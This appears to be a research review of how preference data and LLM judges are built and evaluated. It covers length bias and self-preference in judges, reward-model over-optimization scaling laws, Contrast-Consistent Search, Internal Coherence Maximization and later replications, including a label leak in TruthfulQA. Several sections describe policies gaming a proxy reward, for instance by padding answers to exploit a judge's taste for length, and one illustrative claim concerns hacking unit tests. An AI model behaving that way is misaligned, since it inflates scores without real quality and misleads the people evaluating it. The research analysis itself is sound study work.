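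Even an exact win rate doesn't show how much better the winning answers are. An assistant that always wins on a fifth of the prompts and is evenly matched on the rest has a win rate of 60%, and so does one with a 60% chance of winning on every prompt. The assistant with the higher win rate can even have the lower average score. Suppose assistant A beats assistant B on 60 prompts out of 100 by 0.2 points each, and loses the other 40 by a full point each. A has the higher win rate, but its average score is 0.28 points lower. Someone who worries about rare but serious failures would choose B.

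### What judges like besides quality

Language-model judges favour long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured the effect by asking models to be as concise as possible or to answer in as much detail as possible. The request alone changed the win rates a great deal.

| Model | Asked to be concise: original win rate, length-controlled | No request: original, length-controlled | Asked for detail: original, length-controlled |
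|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9%, 41.9% | 50.0%, 50.0% | 64.3%, 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2%, 18.2% | 15.7%, 25.3% | 24.4%, 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4%, 15.8% | 9.2%, 19.3% | 12.8%, 22.0% |

When asked for detail, GPT-4 Turbo beat its own standard answers 64.3% of the time. Training that only makes an assistant's answers longer could therefore make the assistant seem more helpful.

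The length-controlled win rates in the table come from a statistical correction. Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the judge's past verdicts:

P(judge prefers the tested model) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The model term represents the difference in general quality between the two models, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The length term is a fitted weight times the hyperbolic tangent of the standardized difference in length. This function flattens out, so a very large difference counts for little more than a large one. After fitting the three terms, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate. This estimates what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long.

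The correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, although with only 38 models in common the gain could be partly due to chance (p = 0.07). On the leaderboard, Claude 3 Opus, which writes fairly short answers, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%, while several open models tuned on preferences fell. Dubois and colleagues think developers of open models may have been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers.

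The correction assumes that length is irrelevant, which is wrong when an answer is longer because it includes something the user needs. It also does not remove other biases, such as a preference for lists, though one could add terms for them to the regression. People share some of these biases, so close agreement with Chatbot Arena does not prove that a judge lacks them.

Judges can also favour their own outputs. Dubois and colleagues had three models compare the same answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. Mistral Large's win rate was 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus and 45.5% with Mistral Large itself. Part of that increase came from Mistral Large scoring every challenger higher than GPT-4 Turbo did, since GPT-3.5 Turbo also gained 9.6 points. The researchers find it reassuring that all three judges ranked the five models in the same order, but those models differed widely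 in ability. Two assistants built from one base model may differ by only a few points, and a change of judge could easily reverse their order.

### When the reward rises and quality falls

Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse because it trains the policy to produce whatever answers the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Over-optimization occurs when the reward keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls.

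Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens at OpenAI. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT instead and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or PPO, and tracked both its proxy score and its gold score.

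The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues used a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. The gold score followed

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score climbs early on, and β sets how strongly it bends downward. Both depend on the proxy. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks when d equals α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the peak would be at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. Choosing among more would lower the gold score. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

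Searching for answers with a high proxy score can overstate the gain in quality, or even lower quality. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus random noise of the same variance. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects equally for quality and for noise, so only half of the apparent gain is real. This kind of noise makes the search less effective but never lowers true quality. Quality can fall only when the policy reaches answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the patterns it learned no longer hold. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

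Proxies held up better when they were larger or trained on more data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely improved on chance. The usual KL penalty for drifting from the starting model raised the proxy score at a given distance but not the gold score, so it worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their settings.

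Over-optimization also occurs in methods that leave out the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score, and found that they rose and fell in the same way under DPO and related methods. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well. Correcting for length in the training objective did not eliminate the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

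### How much data is enough?

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, they argue that the greatest possible gain in true reward grows roughly like

√(the smaller of log M and K)

They reason by treating the quality of each answer as a random draw from a bell curve. The best of N draws lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. A policy with a KL limit of K can do about as well as picking the best of e^K answers, which gives the K in the formula. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, so the data cannot support a choice among more than 2M, which gives the log M. The policy should therefore be allowed to drift further as the amount of data grows,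 but only slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by just 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The rule fitted the smallest proxy's peak gold scores with an R² of 0.992, against 0.571 for a straight line in M. A curve in log M without the square root fitted nearly as well, at 0.990, so the exact shape remains uncertain, but the diminishing returns are clear. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, and did not train any policy by reinforcement learning.

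When the researchers randomly changed 33.6% of the labels, the peak score still grew with the amount of data much as it did without the errors. This is encouraging for anyone who replaces careful human labels with cheaper ones. But a base model's errors may not be random. If it consistently mistakes confidence for accuracy, a reward model would learn that mistake.

Over-optimization also affects how to compare two assistants trained with different reward models. After the same number of training steps, one may still be improving while the other has passed its peak, and a single comparison at the end can't reveal this. It is better to score both at intervals throughout training, with a judge that wasn't used to train either one.

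### How independent is the judge?

In the experiments with gold reward models, the gold model's scores are correct by definition. Outside such experiments, every judge makes mistakes, and the comparison is fair only if those mistakes don't favour one side.

If a judging reward model was trained on human labels, as a developer's production reward model normally is, it will share any preference the labellers had for tidy lists or a confident tone. The human-supervised assistant may share it too, because its own reward model was trained on labels from similar people following similar instructions. The judge then gives that assistant higher scores for a habit that doesn't make its answers more helpful. Even a 0.4-point advantage on the judge's scale turns an even match into a 60% win rate for that assistant under the Bradley-Terry formula. An assistant trained without human labels that ties with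 it has therefore probably done better than the result suggests.

A reward model can also be biased towards the unsupervised assistant, because it inherits much from the model it is built on. Malik and colleagues found that on maths, reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct beat ones built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models, whatever the preference data. Wen and colleagues used a Claude base model to label the data for their unsupervised assistant and a Claude reward model to judge it. If models in one family share standards for a good answer that people would not fully endorse, the reward model may favour the unsupervised assistant for that reason. With a single judge, researchers can't separate this effect from the human-supervised assistant's advantage, and they have no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

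Gao and colleagues caution that because reward models resemble one another, a gold reward model may share some of its proxy's errors and miss part of the harm. Their method also leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what they really want. Wen, Zhong and colleagues showed that this gap can be wide. In their experiments with question answering and code, people's approval rose while correctness barely changed.

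A result deserves more trust if it holds under judge models from several developers, which are less likely to share every bias. For code and maths, researchers can run the program or check the final answer instead of using a judge. Human raters are a useful check on ordinary requests if they have enough time. But on questions that people cannot check, human raters and judges trained on human labels may both prefer a convincing answer to a correct one. These are also the questions for which researchers most want to replace human labels. The best available test for them is a set of difficult problems whose answers have already been established by other means.

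## How can a base model label its own preference data?

The simplest way to get preference labels from a base model, prompting it to pick the better of two answers, works badly. When Wen and colleagues tried it with a Llama base model on Alpaca, a dataset of user queries with two responses each, the model picked the better response about 50% of the time, no better than chance. ICM starts from the same kind of model but judges a whole set of labels at once, because if all the labels follow one idea of a good answer, the model should be able to predict each of them from the rest.

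### An earlier method based on consistency

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) had already shown that logical rules can partly replace labels. Its method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), answers yes-or-no questions using a model's internal activations instead of its output text. Collin Burns later co-wrote the ICM paper.

CCS turns each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two statements, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The model reads both, and CCS records its hidden state, a long list of numbers computed from the text, at the end of each one. The two hidden states differ partly because the statements end in different words and partly because one statement is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" state from each "Yes" state and the average "No" state from each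 "No" state.

They then fit a probe, a small formula that converts a hidden state into a probability that the statement is true. If p is the probability for the "Yes" statement and q the probability for the "No" statement, fitting the probe means minimizing the average over all questions of

(p − (1 − q))² + (the smaller of p and q)²

The first part penalizes inconsistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. On its own, it would allow a useless probe that gives every statement a probability of 0.5. The second part penalizes that indecision, so the total penalty is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5, and 0.01 when they are 0.9 and 0.1. The second part would not be enough alone either, because a probe that gave every statement a probability of 0 would get no penalty from it.

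However, the formula gives the same total for probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 as for 0.9 and 0.1, so the probe sorts the questions into two groups without showing which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues described a way to identify the "yes" group without labels, using statements joined by "and", but for simplicity they reported whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for prompting and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct labels. Adding wrongly answered questions to the start of the prompt lowered the prompted accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model apparently still represented the right answers while it was producing wrong ones.

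In CCS, many features besides truth flip between the two statements of a pair, and any of them can satisfy both parts of the formula. To address this weakness, Wen and colleagues kept logical consistency in ICM but added mutual predictability, which they consider more important.

### Scoring a set of labels

ICM uses text and next-token probabilities, not hidden states. Each example is a claim labelled True or False. A preference pair gives two claims, one that response A is more helpful and harmless than response B, and one that reverses the order. To measure how predictable a label is, ICM fills a prompt with all the other claims and their current labels, adds the claim in question and the words "I think this Claim is", and takes the probability that the base model assigns to the label as the next word. With three claims, this takes three prompts, each showing two labels and hiding the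 third.

The mutual predictability of the set is

P = sum over all examples of log(probability of the example's label, given all the other examples and their labels)

Each term is zero or less, so a set scores 0 if the model can predict every label with certainty, and less predictable sets score lower.

A set of labels can score well on this measure without being likely. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) compare it with the joint probability of the labels, for which the model predicts the first label without seeing any others, the second from the first, the third from the first two, and so on. In their example of joint probability, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and nobody puts it on only one of them. The other 70% divide equally among four combinations, such as mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries, at 17.5% each.

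The log of the joint probability is −1.20 for mayonnaise on both and −1.74 for mustard with ketchup. Mutual predictability is 0 for mayonnaise, because each choice determines the other, and −1.39 for mustard with ketchup, because knowing one choice gives the other a probability of only 50%. Mayonnaise scores higher on both measures, although mustard is more common on burgers (35% against 30%). Judging choices together can therefore give a different answer from judging them separately, and ICM relies on this.

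The two measures rank the combinations differently if mayonnaise is rare. Suppose only 2% of people use it on both foods and the other four combinations have 24.5% each. Mayonnaise on both then has the lowest joint probability, with a log of −3.91 against −1.41 for mustard with ketchup, but its mutual predictability is still 0, the highest possible score. An unlikely pattern can therefore score highest if its parts predict one another well enough. Qiu and colleagues mention a similar dispute in philosophy about whether it is circular for beliefs to support one another. Unlikely patterns are probably less of a problem in ICM, because the examples in a prompt rarely determine the next label completely. But the score still doesn't measure how plausible the labels are as a whole.

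Qiu and colleagues also explain that such a search can find correct labels by drawing on information the base model learned in pre-training. Coherence itself adds no facts about the world, so the search works to the extent that the model's predictions match how correct labels are distributed.

The second part of the score, I, is a count of contradictions. For comparisons, the rule is that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true. For maths problems, two solutions with different final answers cannot both be true. The formula checks every example against every other in both orders, so it counts each contradictory pair twice. The full score is

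U = α × P − I

where α sets how much predictability matters relative to contradictions. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50. At that setting a contradictory pair costs two points, and so does a drop in the probability of a single label from 95% to about 91%. Contradictions are therefore cheap.

### Four claims about honesty and code

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
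2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are small programs that check whether other code works, and hacking them means passing without doing the task. The sensible labels are False, True, False, True. The probabilities in this table are invented to show how the arithmetic works, because the paper gives no numbers.

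| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the others (invented) | 50 × P | Contradictions, counted in both orders | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The first three rows show the score working as intended. The labels in the second row are consistent but reverse the usual meaning of "harmless", so they are harder for the model to predict. ICM avoids CCS's problem with direction in this way because its claims and labels are words whose meanings the base model has already learned. The labels in the third row count both honesty and hacking the tests as harmless, which fits no familiar idea of harmlessness, and they have the worst score.

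The last row has the highest score even though it contradicts itself twice. A language model whose prompt contains only "True" labels will tend to predict "True" again, whatever the claims are about, and four penalty points are too few to outweigh this. With these probabilities, the sensible labels score highest only when α is below about 18.5, and the smallest value Wen and colleagues mention is 20. Adding more claims of the same kind wouldn't help, because both parts of the score grow in proportion to the number of pairs. In practice, Wen and colleagues found that searching only for a higher U still produced many contradictions, so they added a separate step to repair them.

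For comparisons, the rule also has to forbid labelling both members of a pair False. Otherwise, labelling everything False would break no rule and would be just as easy to predict as labelling everything True. The paper's example therefore requires the two labels in a pair to differ. Maths problems can't use this requirement because every proposed solution may be wrong, so for them the rule doesn't prevent the model from labelling everything False.

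### The search

Four claims have only 16 possible sets of labels, but 256 claims have about 10^77, which is too many to check. ICM therefore uses a search method based on simulated annealing. It sometimes accepts a change for the worse to avoid getting stuck, and does so less often as the search goes on.

1. ICM picks eight examples at random, gives them random labels and repairs any contradictions.
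2. It picks another example, which may be new or already labelled. An unlabelled example that a consistency rule links to a labelled one is about 100 times more likely to come up.
3. It proposes whichever label the base model finds more probable, given all the current labels.
4. It repairs any contradictions that the new label has introduced.
5. It compares the score of the new set with that of the old one, then accepts or rejects the whole change and goes back to step 2.

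The search starts from eight randomly labelled examples. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues point out in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that even wrongly labelled examples give the model the format and subject of the task. With no examples, Wen and colleagues got almost random results. When they labelled the whole dataset at the start, either at random or by prompting the model directly, the search often got stuck with poor labels. Eight random labels are few enough for later steps to correct, because the search can return to an example and change its label.

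The first version of the ICM paper illustrates the repair step with arithmetic. Suppose the set already contains the labels "5 + 5 = 8 is True" and "3 + 4 = 7 is True", and the new label is "5 + 5 = 10 is True". The two answers to 5 + 5 can't both be right, so ICM can either keep 8 and label 10 False, or accept 10 and change the label of 8 to False. It accepts 10 because the labels then all follow the rules of arithmetic, which makes them easier to predict. ICM makes this repair before scoring because the search would otherwise tend to reject a correct label that contradicted several earlier mistakes.

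The paper's text and pseudocode differ on this step. In the text, ICM chooses the best consistent option, but in the pseudocode it keeps a repair only if the score rises. In the four-claim example, "all true" scores −14.3 and the sensible labels score −21.1, so repairs that each raise the score could never lead from the first to the second. Repair therefore works only if it can lower the score, as the text implies. If it can, a set like "all true" should never become the current set, because ICM also repairs the eight starting labels, and the search compares consistent sets with one another.

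In the last step, ICM always accepts a change that raises the score. If the score falls by some amount, the chance of acceptance is

exp(−fall in score / T)

where T is the temperature. At step n, with the published settings, it is

T = 10 / (1 + 0.99 × log n)

A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step, when the temperature T is 10. The chance falls to about 6% by step 100 and to 2% by step 1,000, when T is about 1.28. The settings also include a minimum temperature of 0.01, but T falls too slowly for any real search to reach it.

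Each label added to the set adds a zero or negative term to P. At α = 50, a new label with a probability of 90% subtracts 5.3 points from the score, so the score rises only if the label adds more than that by making the existing labels more predictable. This helps explain why Wen and colleagues found that a large α usually gave better labels but made the search reject many new ones. When the search became too slow, they lowered α to 20 or 30, based on the search's speed on the training data and without using any correct labels.

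When the search ends, the researchers fine-tune a base model on the labels. For preference data the result is a reward model.

### What the search costs

In a test with 128 examples, ICM needed an average of 2.0 iterations per example on Alpaca, 2.5 on TruthfulQA and 3.9 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The first version of the paper, by Wen and colleagues, gives the same figures but calls them forward passes. A forward pass is one run of the model over a prompt, and the two descriptions imply very different amounts of computation.

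Each iteration takes many forward passes because a new label changes the prompt for every other example, so the model has to process one prompt per labelled example before ICM can calculate the new score. Shrivastava and colleagues calculate that an iteration needs about n/2 passes on average, since the labelled set grows from almost nothing to n examples. For 256 examples, that makes 256 × 128, or about 33,000 passes, even if every example needs only one iteration. With two to four iterations each, the total is between 65,000 and 130,000, and repairs add more. CCS would need 512 passes for 256 questions, one for each statement.

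The amount of computation also grows quickly. Doubling the number of examples roughly quadruples the number of passes, and each pass is slower because the prompt contains more examples. Shrivastava and colleagues found that labelling 256 examples with Llama 3.1 70B took hours on four Nvidia H200 data-centre chips. If the number of passes kept growing at the same rate, 5,000 examples would need at least 12.5 million passes.

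Qiu and colleagues argue that this computation limits ICM to tasks with few possible answers, such as true or false. They propose instead Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method that repeatedly picks one question and draws a new answer to it, given the current answers to all the others. Each step generates one answer without scoring the whole set, so the method can also handle free-form text. Preference labels have only two possible values, so the main obstacle to labeling preferences is the number and length of the examples.

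### A version for larger datasets

Long examples are a problem for ICM because the prompt has to hold all the other examples, and one conversation from a commercial assistant's training data can take up thousands of tokens. In their blog post, Wen and colleagues listed this as one of ICM's two important limitations. In their first version, they worked around the size of such data by labelling about 6,000 examples with ICM, then training a reward model on those examples to label the rest of a set of nearly 400,000.

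The revision introduces a scalable variant that replaces the long prompt with fine-tuning. The base model first labels every example directly, and a repair step removes the contradictions. The algorithm then randomly divides the data into several folds. For each fold, it fine-tunes a model on the labels of the other folds and uses that model to relabel the fold. After another repair, it merges the new labels, trains the model on the whole set and starts the next round with a new random division.

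Measuring mutual predictability exactly in this way would take one fine-tuned model per example, or 5,000 models for 5,000 examples. With ten folds, a round takes ten models plus the one trained on the merged labels. (The paper's text gives the number of models as the dataset size divided by the number of folds, but its pseudocode trains one model per fold.) With folds, however, the model predicts each label from nine-tenths of the data instead of all the other examples, which probably matters little when the dataset is large.

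Claims that could contradict one another always go into the same fold. Otherwise, the model could be trained on the label for "A is better than B" and use it to infer the label for "B is better than A" when relabelling another fold. A mistake in the first label would then carry over to the second.

The algorithm also repairs inconsistent labels more simply. Within each group of related claims, it keeps the label the model is most confident in and changes the others to agree with it. For example, if the model gives "A is better than B" a 70% chance of being true and "B is better than A" a 60% chance, the first claim stays True and the second becomes False. This avoids fine-tuning a separate model for every possible repair, but if the most confident label is wrong, the algorithm changes the others to agree with the mistake.

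Testing labels on examples the model wasn't trained on resembles cross-validation, a common way to check statistical models. A commenter on Wen and colleagues' post used cross-validation to search for labels with probes on hidden states. Shrivastava and colleagues found that a probe of this kind performed about as well as CCS. They think this is because both favour labels that divide the examples by a wide margin. The two methods may therefore be more similar than their descriptions suggest, at least when applied to hidden states.

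The scalable variant also differs from the original search in more than speed. It starts by labelling everything directly. The original search often got stuck when it started this way, but the variant may recover because it relabels the whole dataset in every round. It doesn't calculate U, has no temperature, and can't reject a change that makes the labels worse. It chooses each fold's new labels to fit the old labels of the other folds, which change in the same round. In effect, the variant is repeated self-training with a consistency rule. Wen and colleagues used it to label the data for their Claude 4 Sonnet assistant, so that assistant's results are evidence about the variant, not the original search.

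## Are labels a model makes for itself as good as human ones?

Wen and colleagues tested the original ICM search, rather than the scalable variant, on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and public datasets, so other researchers could try to repeat the work. With 2,000 to 2,600 training examples, ICM's labels were about as useful as golden labels and slightly more useful than individual people's preferences. Other researchers have since come close to these results with much simpler methods, but they also found that golden labels were more useful than model-made ones when there were about 30,000 golden labels.

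### The Llama experiments

The experiments use True-or-False claims from three datasets. In TruthfulQA, each claim is a possible answer to a question, and in Alpaca, each claim compares two responses. For GSM8K, language models wrote several solutions to each maths problem. A solution's golden label depends on its reasoning as well as its final answer, so the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare its steps with those in the dataset.

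The researchers labelled each training set with ICM, fine-tuned a base model on the labels and measured how often the tuned model's answers matched the golden labels of separate test examples. They then repeated the training with labels from other sources. To get GPT-4o's labels, they sampled ten verdicts from it on each example and took the majority. The table also includes CCS, which involves no fine-tuning.

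| Task and base model | Training examples, test examples | Golden or human labels | GPT-4o labels | ICM labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 2,560, 2,971 | 78.1% (golden) | 75.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 70B | 2,560, 1,000 | 92.0% (golden) | 81.9% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca, Llama 3.1 70B | 2,048, 933 | 65.5% (one person's label per pair) | 65.2% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

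When the researchers simply asked the base models for each label, the models scored 48% on GSM8K, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca. A common way to compare methods is to calculate how much of the gap between this starting point and golden labels a method closes:

share of the gap closed = (score with the method − score of the untrained model) / (score with golden labels − score of the untrained model)

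ICM closed 96% of the gap on GSM8K and 97% on TruthfulQA. With the smaller Llama model, it fell moderately short of golden labels on TruthfulQA, which would make sense if the method depends on what the base model already knows. ICM also beat commercial chat models on all three tasks, but that comparison is weaker because the chat models had no fine-tuning for these tasks.

The CCS figures are the best results across every layer of the model and both ways of deciding which group is "true", so the researchers needed the correct labels to pick them. Even with this help, CCS scored at least ten points below ICM and barely beat guessing on Alpaca.

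### Beating human labels by a human standard

Alpaca is the closest of these tasks to training an assistant, and the only one in the table where ICM beat the best alternative. Each of its human training labels comes from one person, whereas each test label is the majority vote of four people. ICM's labels therefore predicted the view of a small group better than 2,048 individual choices did. Because human judgement is still the standard in this test, the result doesn't show that the model has a better idea of helpfulness than people have.

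A model trained on majority labels, which contain fewer individual slips, might have beaten both, but the experiment included no such model.

The lead of 2.5 points is also uncertain. With 933 test examples, each Alpaca score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The paper reports a variation of 0.6 to 0.7 points between runs, but this doesn't capture the sampling error, because every run used the same test examples. The two models also answered the same examples, so the difference between them is more reliable than their separate scores would suggest. How much more depends on how often exactly one of them is right:

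standard error of the difference = √((share of examples where exactly one model is right − difference²) / number of examples)

If exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of the examples, the 95% interval for ICM's lead runs from about 0.5 to 4.5 points. If the share is 20%, the interval runs from −0.4 to 5.4, so the two kinds of label might be equally good. It is safer to conclude that ICM's labels roughly matched single human labels than that they were better.

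Training on GPT-4o's labels led to almost the same Alpaca score as training on human labels. Wen and colleagues suggest that the human data GPT-4o learned from may limit its judgement of helpfulness. GPT-4o judged each example separately, while ICM repaired contradictions between examples. These repairs could be a simpler explanation for some of ICM's advantage, and they could also be applied to GPT-4o's labels.

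### A task that people do badly

The motivation for training without human labels is that people may judge some tasks worse than the model does. Wen and colleagues did not show this for any of these three tasks, so they added one where people do badly. The model sees two posts from the Blog Authorship Corpus, one by a man and one by a woman, and has to pick the one more likely to be by a man. The correct answers come from the bloggers' self-reported gender, so they don't depend on a judge's opinion.

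Five native speakers with long experience of reading and writing labelled 100 test pairs and 48 training pairs. They were right on 60% of the test pairs and 53.8% of the training pairs. Llama 3.1 70B reached 79.7% accuracy with ICM's labels, 80.5% with golden labels and 77.0% with GPT-4o's. With 100 test pairs, the human score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, but even 70% would be well below the model's accuracy. The model did much worse with the 48 human-labelled examples in its prompt than with ICM's labels.

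This is good evidence that a base model can do a task more accurately than the people who would otherwise label it, but weaker evidence that it needs ICM to do so. In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues ran the same task and found that the base model scored about 75% when they simply asked it, compared with about 65% in Wen and colleagues' experiment. They aren't sure why the scores differ, but think the wording and format of the prompt may be part of the reason. Their 75% is already higher than the human labellers' score, and adding golden labels to the prompt raised it only to about 78%.

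### Which parts of ICM matter?

Wen and colleagues tested whether a base model would do well on these tasks after training on almost any reasonable labels, even ones with many mistakes. They made sets of labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had random errors, and put each set in the prompt as examples. ICM's labels gave substantially better results. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, fit the model's own understanding of the task.

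Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, found the same effect on a different kind of question. Feng is also an author of the ICM paper. The team used ICM to predict how people in a given country or political party answer survey questions, then changed the labels to make them less predictable from one another without changing their accuracy. With the altered labels, Llama 3.1 70B scored about eight points lower on both sets of survey questions. On the international survey, it did no better than with no examples.

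Both experiments used labels only as examples in a prompt. ICM's advantage may be smaller in fine-tuning, which can average out random errors but not consistent ones.

Wen and colleagues also tested how ICM depends on its starting labels and on the consistency rule. On TruthfulQA, accuracy fell only moderately when all the starting labels were wrong, and removing the consistency rule also did only moderate harm. On Alpaca, however, the search without the rule almost always gave every example the same label.

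The researchers still consider mutual predictability the most important part of ICM, because the best runs without the consistency rule were often about as good as those with it. But someone without correct labels can't check which run is best, so a rule that prevents most failures may be more useful to them than a higher best score.

Shrivastava and colleagues approached the question from the other side and built simple methods from parts of ICM, leaving out the search for mutually predictable labels. Their simplest method puts a few examples with random labels in the prompt. Another, called bootstrapping, works in rounds:

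1. The base model labels some training examples with no help.
2. The researchers put eight of these examples and their labels in a prompt, half of them True and half False, and the model labels a new batch.
3. The new labels become the examples in a longer prompt, which the researchers use on the test questions or to label data for fine-tuning.

Their best method also repairs contradictions after each round, much as ICM's scalable variant does. The ranges below cover the different datasets.

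| Method | Share of the gap to golden labels in a prompt | Share of the gap to golden fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

On Alpaca, the base model prompted with a single randomly labeled example came within one point of its score with golden labels. This makes Alpaca a poor test of label quality, at least for labels in a prompt. GSM8K is a better test, since the model scored about 61% with random labels and about 68% with golden labels.

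Making the labels consistent helped greatly even without bootstrapping. The researchers had the base model label the data directly, fixed the contradictions and fine-tuned on the result. On Alpaca and GSM8K, this almost matched fine-tuning on golden labels, but it was not enough on TruthfulQA. Keeping only the labels the model was most confident about added little after the first round of bootstrapping.

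Fabien Roger, who supervised this work, had written under Wen and colleagues' post that he didn't understand why consistency and mutual predictability worked so well together. After seeing the follow-up experiments, he added that he was "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". Another commenter, who was also trying to replicate ICM, agreed that consistency seemed much more important, and also credited the words that name each task, such as "helpfulness", which indicate what kind of label the model should look for.

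Mutual predictability may still play a part in the simple methods. Bootstrapping picks each new label by conditioning on earlier ones, so it tends to produce labels that predict one another, as Shrivastava and colleagues acknowledge. According to the theory of Qiu and colleagues, bootstrapping roughly samples sets of labels in proportion to their overall probability under the model, whereas ICM searches for a set with an especially high score. If so, some coherence among the labels may help, while searching for more of it may add little. Bootstrapping also uses far less compute than ICM, and labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes.

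### What happens with more labels

Wen and colleagues used only a small part of the labelled data available for Alpaca and GSM8K. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training sets from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, accuracy after fine-tuning on golden labels rose by about ten points. The unsupervised methods gained less, and most gained nothing. Some collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data.

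The collapse happened when the model kept relabelling the data during training, which let early mistakes influence later labels. Generating all the labels in advance prevented the collapse, but the larger training sets still did no better than the small ones. The researchers think a larger fine-tuning run teaches the model something new, while its own labels can only bring out what it has already learned.

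On Alpaca, the labels that gained from the extra data are human preferences. Human labels can therefore add something the model's own labels lack, although some of the gain may come from habits that the training and test labellers share.

These results show only that a model's own labels were as good as about 2,000 human labels, far fewer than OpenAI collected for InstructGPT. In Wen and colleagues' tests with Claude-based reward models, ICM's advantage shrank or disappeared as the number of human labels grew.

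Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM itself on the larger sets, where the original search would be far too slow. The scalable variant could handle that many examples, but it also relies on repeated self-training, so it could collapse in a similar way.

The datasets also favoured unsupervised methods. They contained roughly equal numbers of True and False examples, and no other feature stood out more than the one the researchers wanted. A follow-up paper, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), argues that such datasets could make the methods look better than they are.

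### Leakage and a misplaced space

The TruthfulQA results have a more specific problem, because the consistency rule used the correct ("golden") labels. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the rule required answers to the same question to share a label if their golden labels matched, and to have opposite labels if they differed. The rule therefore gave ICM information about which answers had the same golden label, though not about which were true.

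The rule provides a lot of information. A question with six answers has 64 possible sets of labels. If two of the answers are true and four are false, the rule leaves only two sets, the correct one and its opposite. One of the researchers' examples asks for the biggest city in Europe that does not host a national government. The dataset's answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, all with the same golden label. A model that is sure about one of these cities can therefore label all four correctly.

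Wen and colleagues had found their results suspiciously good and looked for this kind of mistake. They reran the experiment on several datasets and once copied the data into a new file without the labels. This last check would have missed the leak if the new file still showed which answers belonged together.

The leak can't explain everything, since removing the consistency rule caused only a moderate drop on TruthfulQA. But it makes the nine-point lead over GPT-4o's labels on that dataset hard to interpret, because GPT-4o judged each answer separately. The rules for Alpaca and GSM8K don't have this problem, because they use only the order of the two responses and the final answers to the maths problems, which anyone can see without knowing the correct answers.

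Shrivastava and colleagues also found a small flaw in ICM's published code, which left a space at the end of each prompt, just before the model had to answer True or False. Llama models usually treat a space as part of the word that follows it, with numbers the main exception, so they have rarely seen a word come after a separate space. Given "The capital of France is" with a space at the end, the model continued with a distance in kilometres from Spain, but it answered Paris when the space was removed.

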